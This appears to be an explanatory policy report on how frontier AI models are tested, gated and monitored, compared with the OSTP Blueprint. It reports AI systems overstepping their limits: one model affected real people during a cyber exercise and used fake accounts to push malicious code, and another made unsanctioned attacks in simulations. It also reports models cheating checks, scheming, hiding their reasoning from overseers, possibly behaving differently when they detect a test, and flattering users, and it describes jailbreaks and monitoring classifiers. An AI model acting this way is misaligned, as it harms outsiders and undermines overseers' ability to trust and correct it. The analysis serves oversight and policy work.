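A frontier model has no single job like predicting sepsis, so testers look for particular abilities. The US and British governments used the main methods in late 2024, when their AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The US institute is now CAISI, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both models are long out of date, but testers still use these methods:

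- Question answering: the model answers a set of questions. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person checks the grading.
- Agent tasks: the model receives software tools in a virtual environment and works step by step until it finishes the task or runs out of steps.
- Expert probing: a scientist watches the model work and explores what it can and cannot do.
- Red-teaming: specialists look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get the model to answer requests it should refuse.

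The mix of automated scoring and human judgment matches what OSTP asked for. The institutes compared each model mainly with models already available. The table gives figures from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
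|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Some of these gaps are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer of the 40 public challenges than the best comparison model, a difference of 2.5 points. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error, and they called all the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

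In biology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When the US testers gave it bioinformatics software, it improved and sometimes beat the experts. The tested version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their instructions and helped it recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. Test scores therefore depend partly on how well the testers set up the model.

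The institutes tested safeguards only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the version of its built-in protections that the US testers tried, and the British testers also routinely got past the protections. Both institutes noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse and that these results alone could not determine the model's risks.

### Testing with the protections on and off

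Evaluators usually measure a model's abilities with its protections switched off, because a refusal can hide what the model knows. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested several models on laboratory methods in molecular biology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions but did better than any other model on those it answered. Counting its refusals as wrong answers would have made it look much less capable. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organizations on June 26, 2026, was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology tests.

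Anthropic has released the same model in two forms. It gave most customers Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. A capability evaluation of Mythos 5 therefore shows much of what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, but only a safeguard evaluation can measure how likely that failure is.

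Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of such tests for released models. The company tries to jailbreak each model into helping with chemical or biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7 percent for chemical weapons on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds would be about 69 percent on the Google model and 25 percent on the OpenAI model. These are only rough illustrations, because real attempts are not independent. A trick that fails once will often fail again, and an attacker learns from failures. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they stay out of models' training data.

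### A simulated test in 2026

By 2026, UK AISI also tested how models behave when nobody has asked them to do anything wrong, partly because of an incident in its own testing. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The safeguards were off, and UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests.

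Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, UK AISI tested it for the same behavior using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario so that no action reaches the real world. The testers asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and switched off the filters that would normally block unauthorized activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

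UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a range of unauthorized attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The attacks included supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it depends on. Because the filters were off, the test measured the model's tendencies, not how often an attack would get through in the released product.

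This test has no close counterpart in the Blueprint. OSTP asked developers to look for unintended harm and deliberate misuse, but it did not discuss a system that initiates a harmful action on its own during an ordinary task.

### Trials of whether a model helps novices

The tests described so far mostly leave out the person who would use the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on how much a model would help a novice, which a written test cannot determine. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much a model helps its users (the "uplift") by assigning some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then comparing the results.

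Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by an advocacy group, lists one trial at Anthropic and none at the other six. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested only planning, and a good plan does not show that its writer could carry it out.

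*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no laboratory protocols. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

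The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent), which is not a statistically significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, but that gap could also be due to chance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was larger and statistically significant.

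The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

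The trial's designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

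### Human performance as a floor and as a warning

The Blueprint treats human performance as the minimum a system should meet. In tests for dangerous abilities, however, a high score relative to humans is often worrying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's below-expert scores in biology were reassuring. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model had beaten every human expert who took SecureBio's molecular biology test, which was a reason for more caution even though the same knowledge would help an honest biologist.

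A hospital should worry that a test makes a model look better than it is, as Epic's did, but frontier testers looking for dangerous abilities should worry that a test makes a model look worse, because they set it up poorly or the model refused to answer. They therefore remove safeguards and supply tools to try to find the best performance a determined user could get, whereas testing under the Blueprint is meant to measure typical performance in ordinary conditions.

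Uplift trials come closest to the Blueprint's comparison. Hong and colleagues compared people who had a new tool with people using existing methods, a comparison the sepsis studies lacked. The main result was mildly reassuring about the models' danger, though it would have been disappointing if the trial had tested them as a teaching aid for laboratory beginners.

Human baselines are also becoming less useful for ruling out danger. If a model cannot answer written questions that experts find easy, it probably cannot guide an amateur through the practical work. If it beats the experts, the test shows little about whether it could, since the models in the Hong trial did well on biology benchmarks but gave novices limited help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models are rapidly passing expert baselines. In cybersecurity, they could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time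 on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. As models pass the written tests, developers have to use slower and more expensive ones, such as laboratory trials, or assume that the danger is real.

### Whether the product works

Frontier safety testing largely leaves out the "effective" half of the principle. The 2024 government tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and safeguards. They did not measure whether either model gave its users reliable answers, or whether a business that adopted it would do better.

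Developers do measure usefulness. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, mentions gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. But these gains are relative to an earlier model's general abilities, not to the procedure a customer already uses. A food-assistance office cannot learn from a better coding benchmark score whether the model will apply the office's income rules correctly.

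There is a reasonable case for this division of labor, since the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every use. The agency or company that deploys it knows the job, can see the existing error rate and has a reason to care. Customers may also notice when a product fails at ordinary tasks, but market feedback provides no warning before a catastrophe.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor. They had medical staff, patient records and a strong interest in accuracy, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. If hospitals did not detect a weak predictor for a single disease, a small business is unlikely to do better with a chatbot that can discuss anything. The Blueprint holds both developers and users responsible, so a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures alone.

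Some frontier safety tests also provide evidence about effectiveness, though that is not their purpose. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon did so in 8.0 percent of runs. Gray Swan classes this as a hazard related to loss of human control, but it is also a product failure for a customer who asked for working software and received software that only passes the checks. In the laboratory trial, AI users' belief that the models were helping them declined between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

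### When the test differs from use

Neither hospital tests nor frontier tests ever quite reproduce the conditions in which a system is used. Epic's billing codes were a poor measure of patients' actual condition, and biology benchmarks were a poor measure of a beginner's work in a laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer. In the Hong trial, the models frequently gave novices incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices may have lacked the knowledge to notice the errors.

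Safeguards can also look stronger in tests than in use. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, and the chatbots' protections failed to stop them. This is compatible with the low jailbreak rates in Gray Swan's tests, because a person who spends days on the problem can rephrase, divide a request into harmless-looking parts or switch to another chatbot. The subject may also differ, since those tests cover chemical or biological weapons and a plan for an attack need not involve them.

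More realistic tests can harm people outside the test. UK AISI's exercise with internet access was realistic enough to reveal behavior that a sealed test might have missed, but it harmed outsiders. The simulation for GPT-6 Astra protected outsiders but may have been less convincing. A hospital can avoid this problem by running a predictor silently on real patients. An AI agent is harder to test this way because its actions change what happens next.

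Unlike a sepsis score, a language model can sometimes pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy task or an implausible scenario, and may then behave differently. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested in these exercises, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the newer models had learned to behave better through training or had recognized the evaluation.

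A model that recognizes a test might avoid conduct that it would engage in elsewhere, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. It might also treat a simulated attack as a game and do things that it would not do to a real company, in which case Astra's results would overstate the danger. Tests of ability mainly risk underestimating a model, because it can do badly on purpose but cannot show a skill it lacks.

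A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it usually does. Testers can look for a difference by running the same task in more and less realistic versions, or by checking whether the model behaves worse in runs where its written reasoning shows no suspicion of a test. The second method helps only if the model writes down its suspicions, which it may not do. Testers can also build tests from records of real use, so that there are fewer artificial details for the model to notice. This works better for everyday tasks than for rare catastrophes, for which there are few real records to copy.

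## What follows when a system fails a test

The Blueprint states that a decision to withhold a system, or to withdraw one already in use, should be among the possible results of testing and monitoring. This is a weak requirement, because a company can meet it by briefly considering whether to withhold a product and then releasing it.

The closest OSTP came to setting a pass mark was the human baseline, which concerns how well a system performs. On safety, it wrote that a system found to endanger people unintentionally should not be used "until the risk can be mitigated", but it did not say how much mitigation is enough. Senior people in the organization that builds or runs the system make that decision, and nobody outside can overrule them. Since 2022, agencies, developers and the government have filled this gap in different ways.

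| | Federal agencies (OMB, 2025) | Frontier developers | US government, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-impact use lacks a minimum practice | A model reaches a capability threshold | Officials judge a model dangerous, with no published standard |
| Who decides | The agency | Company leaders | The Commerce Department and White House offices |
| Consequence | The agency stops using the system | The company adds protections or delays the release | The company withdraws the model or limits who gets it |
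| Way out | A waiver from the Chief AI Officer | A revision of the framework | Negotiation with officials |

As written, the agency duty to stop use is the firmest of the three, but it depends on procedure. An agency must stop if it skips a required step, but it can go ahead with mediocre results if it completes every step and an official signs to accept the risk.

### From a test result to a release decision

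Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a new model does well on the company's biology tests, for example, staff write a report comparing the results with the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A second report covers those safeguards and how well they held up in tests. The group then makes a recommendation to senior management, which makes the decision.

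Reaching a threshold is therefore different from failing a test in the Blueprint's sense. The sepsis predictor failed because it performed worse than its maker claimed, so the natural response was to stop using it or improve it. A frontier model reaches a threshold by doing unusually well at something dangerous, and the natural response is to add safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest threshold for cybersecurity and still released it to the public. The company blocks a release only if it concludes that its own safeguards are inadequate, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves much of that decision to its judgment.

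Google DeepMind uses a similar sequence. Its staff write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before a general release.

OpenAI's 2025 text also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

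### How the promises to pause changed

The first frameworks contained firmer promises. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could meet its own safety procedures. OpenAI's December 2023 framework used a four-level scale of risk, measured after safeguards. The company would release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below.

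OpenAI dropped that scale in 2025, saying it wanted clearer levels tied to specific commitments. The new version is easier to follow, but it replaced a fixed limit on remaining risk with a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient. The exception for competitors also creates a difficulty, because a company under commercial pressure has to decide for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable.

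In May 2025, Anthropic also loosened its stricter security standard about a week before first needing it. The standard no longer had to protect against some sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just as it was about to apply.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead committed the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections without help from governments or the rest of the industry. According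 to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds to force a decision, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

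Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would not affect anyone else. But a pause by a leading company might persuade a government to act, or give rivals a reason to slow down too. The new condition is also hard to meet, because a company rarely knows how far ahead it is. If every developer waits for a clear lead before pausing, and none is sure it has one, none will pause. Still, a promise that a company would break under pressure is not worth much, and a company that admits this at least tells the public what to expect.

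The Blueprint has no exception for competition, so a hospital could not defend a poor sepsis predictor on the grounds that another hospital uses a worse one.

### Claude Opus 4: stricter protections and a release

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 is a fairly clear example of a company acting on a threshold. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, and it had released every earlier model under level 2. The company applied level 3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the corresponding threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

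Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial of the kind described earlier, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as high. The groups were small, and the company considered the result inconclusive.

Level 3 added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about these weapons while the model is still writing. It also tightened security for the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision.

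Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too readily. In the system card it published with the model, Anthropic attributed much of the problem to a training error it had since fixed.

Under the Blueprint, Anthropic would have had to look for deliberate misuse and reduce the risk in proportion to its impact, so extra protections were consistent with the principle. But OSTP gave no way to tell when a model needs them. The most important feature of the decision was that Anthropic acted while the evidence was still uncertain, and nothing in the principle would have called for that.

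### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawal by government order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using Mythos's hacking abilities. According to a source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

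US officials, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from both models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign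 employees.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, although Axios attributed it to the White House. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal charges in the letter. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

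The evidence for such a drastic step was thin. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had every reason to play the finding down, but outsiders took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the controls, writing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws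 but "not uniquely good".

The government's position also has some merit. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at hacking than any other model and nearly all human experts. If safeguards are the only barrier to using that ability, officials could reasonably worry that one small gap meant there were larger ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

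Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. On June 26 Lutnick allowed some US companies and agencies to use Mythos again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The government lifted the controls on June 30. The next day Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations that the government had approved (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*).

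Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, testers at the department that ordered the withdrawal did not think the original safeguards had failed.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in drafting it. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

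- How far does it take the attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the third, because it essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. As of June, Anthropic had not explained how to combine the scores, so the proposal does not yet have a pass mark.

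The Blueprint could support a temporary withdrawal, but only on a strict reading. OSTP wrote that developers may have to roll back a launched system to reduce a risk, and that measures should be proportionate to the harm. Amazon's finding had hurt nobody, and other models could do most of what it revealed. OSTP also left national security to separate safeguards and the decision to roll back a system to its developer. The order did not match the risk well because it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a criminal with a US passport could have kept using Fable 5.

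### GPT-5.6: a limited launch at the government's request

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. This was the first time US officials had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, which had published the Blueprint four years earlier.

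The government intervened in the launch of GPT-5.6 even though the model had not failed a test. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected officials to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20.

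OpenAI's own framework would have allowed a wider release. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It still thought a phased release sensible, because benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it objected to the government's control over access, which it said should not become "the long-term default".

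The administration soon lifted the limits, approving a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Blueprint would not have required the limits, because it does not discuss releasing a system in stages. But a small launch can serve as the realistic testing that the principle calls for. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work with the new safeguards. That is a question of effectiveness, which frontier safety tests rarely measure.

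### Whether this amounts to licensing

In his June 2 order on frontier models, President Trump wrote that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal commentary site Just Security notes that a president would need a basis in statute to create such a requirement, that the order did not invoke one, and that courts would otherwise quickly stop it.

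The Commerce Department's export controls came ten days later. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework together amount to licensing in practice. The controls apply to one company, but other companies can see from them what may happen if they refuse a request. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a later article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers. An administration official gave Axios a narrower account, saying that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos, and that only models at that level would need to go through the government.

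That would be a kind of threshold, but outsiders can't check it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June 12 decision arbitrary because it did not follow from a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It also objects that the decision came after the release, when customers already depended on the model. The government's poor relations with Anthropic add to the suspicion. Conner writes that the Defense Department had been fighting in court since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

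Few of these critics want the government to stay out altogether. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On the day of the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials who believed a dangerous model was already in public hands could not have waited for such a law. Their decision to tell Anthropic so little is harder to justify, because the company had to fix the problem. Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, although it had by then reviewed a report it believed was behind the order.

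The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system may miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the 30-day review is too short. The report suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

### Models that stay inside the company

By November 2026, the debate had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

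Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a cover story for the people checking it. Neither company has published the test results behind these accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or how serious it is. Some sources think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

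Executives make the final decision, and Mills does not report that either company has made a general decision to withhold its models. One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

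Anthropic is right about internal use. Unreleased models were behind some of the most serious incidents of the year, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Deciding not to release a model would not have prevented that harm.

The Blueprint is stricter on this point than the positions the companies have debated. OSTP wrote that a system with unintended safety violations "should not be used until the risk can be mitigated", and use includes use by the developer's own staff. The principle applies only to systems that could meaningfully affect the public, which include a model that breaks into another company's computers. Read literally, it would require a developer to stop running such a model until it had mitigated the risk, even if it never planned to sell access. OSTP also wanted the people in charge to give enough weight to risk "against competing concerns".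 Employees at the frontier companies told Mills they feared their executives would choose profits over safety.

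## Monitoring after release

A developer can withdraw a faulty system only if someone notices the fault. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy therefore asked for monitoring for as long as a system is in use, to keep its performance from falling "below an acceptable level over time". Performance might fall because conditions change, the developer modifies the system after release, or something unexpected happens.

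Those who run the system should continuously measure its performance and the harm it does, and update it when necessary. They should monitor the hardware, the incoming data and the human operators as well as the algorithm. Measuring harm separately makes sense because a system can work exactly as designed and still hurt people. For example, stalkers used the tracking device on OSTP's list, and no accuracy figure would have revealed this. After release, its maker made the device emit an occasional noise and sent alerts to people when one was moving with them, but some phones could not receive the alerts.

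The Blueprint called for some manual monitoring, an earlier version of the system to fall back on, and checks on the actual accuracy of predictions, "not just a human operator's determination of their accuracy".

### How a predictor drifts

Performance drift is a decline in a system's results as the world around it changes, and it can go unnoticed. For example, a hypothetical hospital's sepsis predictor sorts 1,000 patients a month into three groups, and staff examine everyone with a predicted risk of 15 percent or more. At launch the predictions are exactly right. Over the next year the hospital begins to take sicker patients, but the predictor's data do not capture the reasons, so it gives the same scores as before.

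| Predicted risk | Patients | Sepsis cases at launch | Sepsis cases a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 28 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 113 |

At launch, staff examine the 100 patients in the highest group, find 30 cases and miss 34. A year later they examine the same number, find 45 cases and miss 68. The number of missed cases has doubled, but 45 percent of the alerts are now right, up from 30 percent, so nurses who see only the flagged patients could honestly report that the predictor had improved.

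This is why OSTP did not want to rely on operators' opinions. The evidence of decline is in the records of the 900 patients who triggered no alert. Someone who read a random sample of those records each month would find sepsis in about 8 percent of them, up from 4 percent at launch.

The remedy here is recalibration, which corrects the predicted risks without changing how the system ranks patients. The predictor still puts the three groups in the right order, so the hospital only has to relabel 2 percent as 4, 10 as 20 and 30 as 45. The middle group now exceeds the 15 percent limit, so staff examine 300 patients, three times as many as before, and find 85 of the 113 cases. The hospital may decide that this is too much work and raise the limit, but it would then know how many cases it was choosing to miss.

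Recalibration would not be enough if the ranking itself were wrong. This could happen if, for example, the laboratory switched to a new blood test whose results the predictor processes incorrectly. The developer would then have to correct the data or retrain the model.

Going back to an earlier version helps most when the developer's update caused the problem. It does little when the patients have changed, because the old version would also be inaccurate for them. In that case, the safer fallback may be the procedure staff used before they had a predictor. Federal agencies must watch for this kind of decline in their high-impact systems, though OMB's current memo has looser human review requirements than its first.

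### What frontier developers watch

A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, so it can check a model's predictions. Chatbot developers can rarely check answers this way, because people ask chatbots for almost anything and seldom report the results. Frontier developers mostly monitor for danger instead.

Misuse is one danger to monitor after release. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate, from the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they could have done without it. Uplift trials estimate the same thing before release, with volunteers in place of real attackers. Anthropic thinks commentators focus too much on AI that develops large numbers of exploits, and that the greater risk is the help attackers get at every stage of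 an attack. If that is right, pre-release tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws cover only part of the problem, and developers could hardly have learned this from the tests alone.

Developers also watch for attempts to defeat their safeguards. Classifiers detect some attempts automatically, but outsiders find gaps too, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Safeguards undergo something like drift, since attackers learn new techniques while the classifier stays the same. Making the classifier stricter helps, but it also blocks more harmless requests, much as the recalibrated sepsis predictor sends staff to more healthy patients.

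The third subject is the model's own behavior. An AI agent that browses the web or runs code can do damage even if its user means no harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes a classifier for the company's tests that detects when a model aggressively probes its testing environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

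OSTP was concerned with a different kind of mistake, in which operators such as nurses and caseworkers might misread a score or trust it too much. Its monitoring instructions mainly cover whether a system still works. Frontier developers have less formal ways to monitor whether their systems still work, and in April 2025 OpenAI found that its methods were not good enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

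GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each a "post-deployment modification" in the Blueprint's terms. The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update was released with this problem.

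OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

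Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in several ways:

- Its standard evaluations, run on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users. The company tracked hallucination and deception mostly to measure overall progress.
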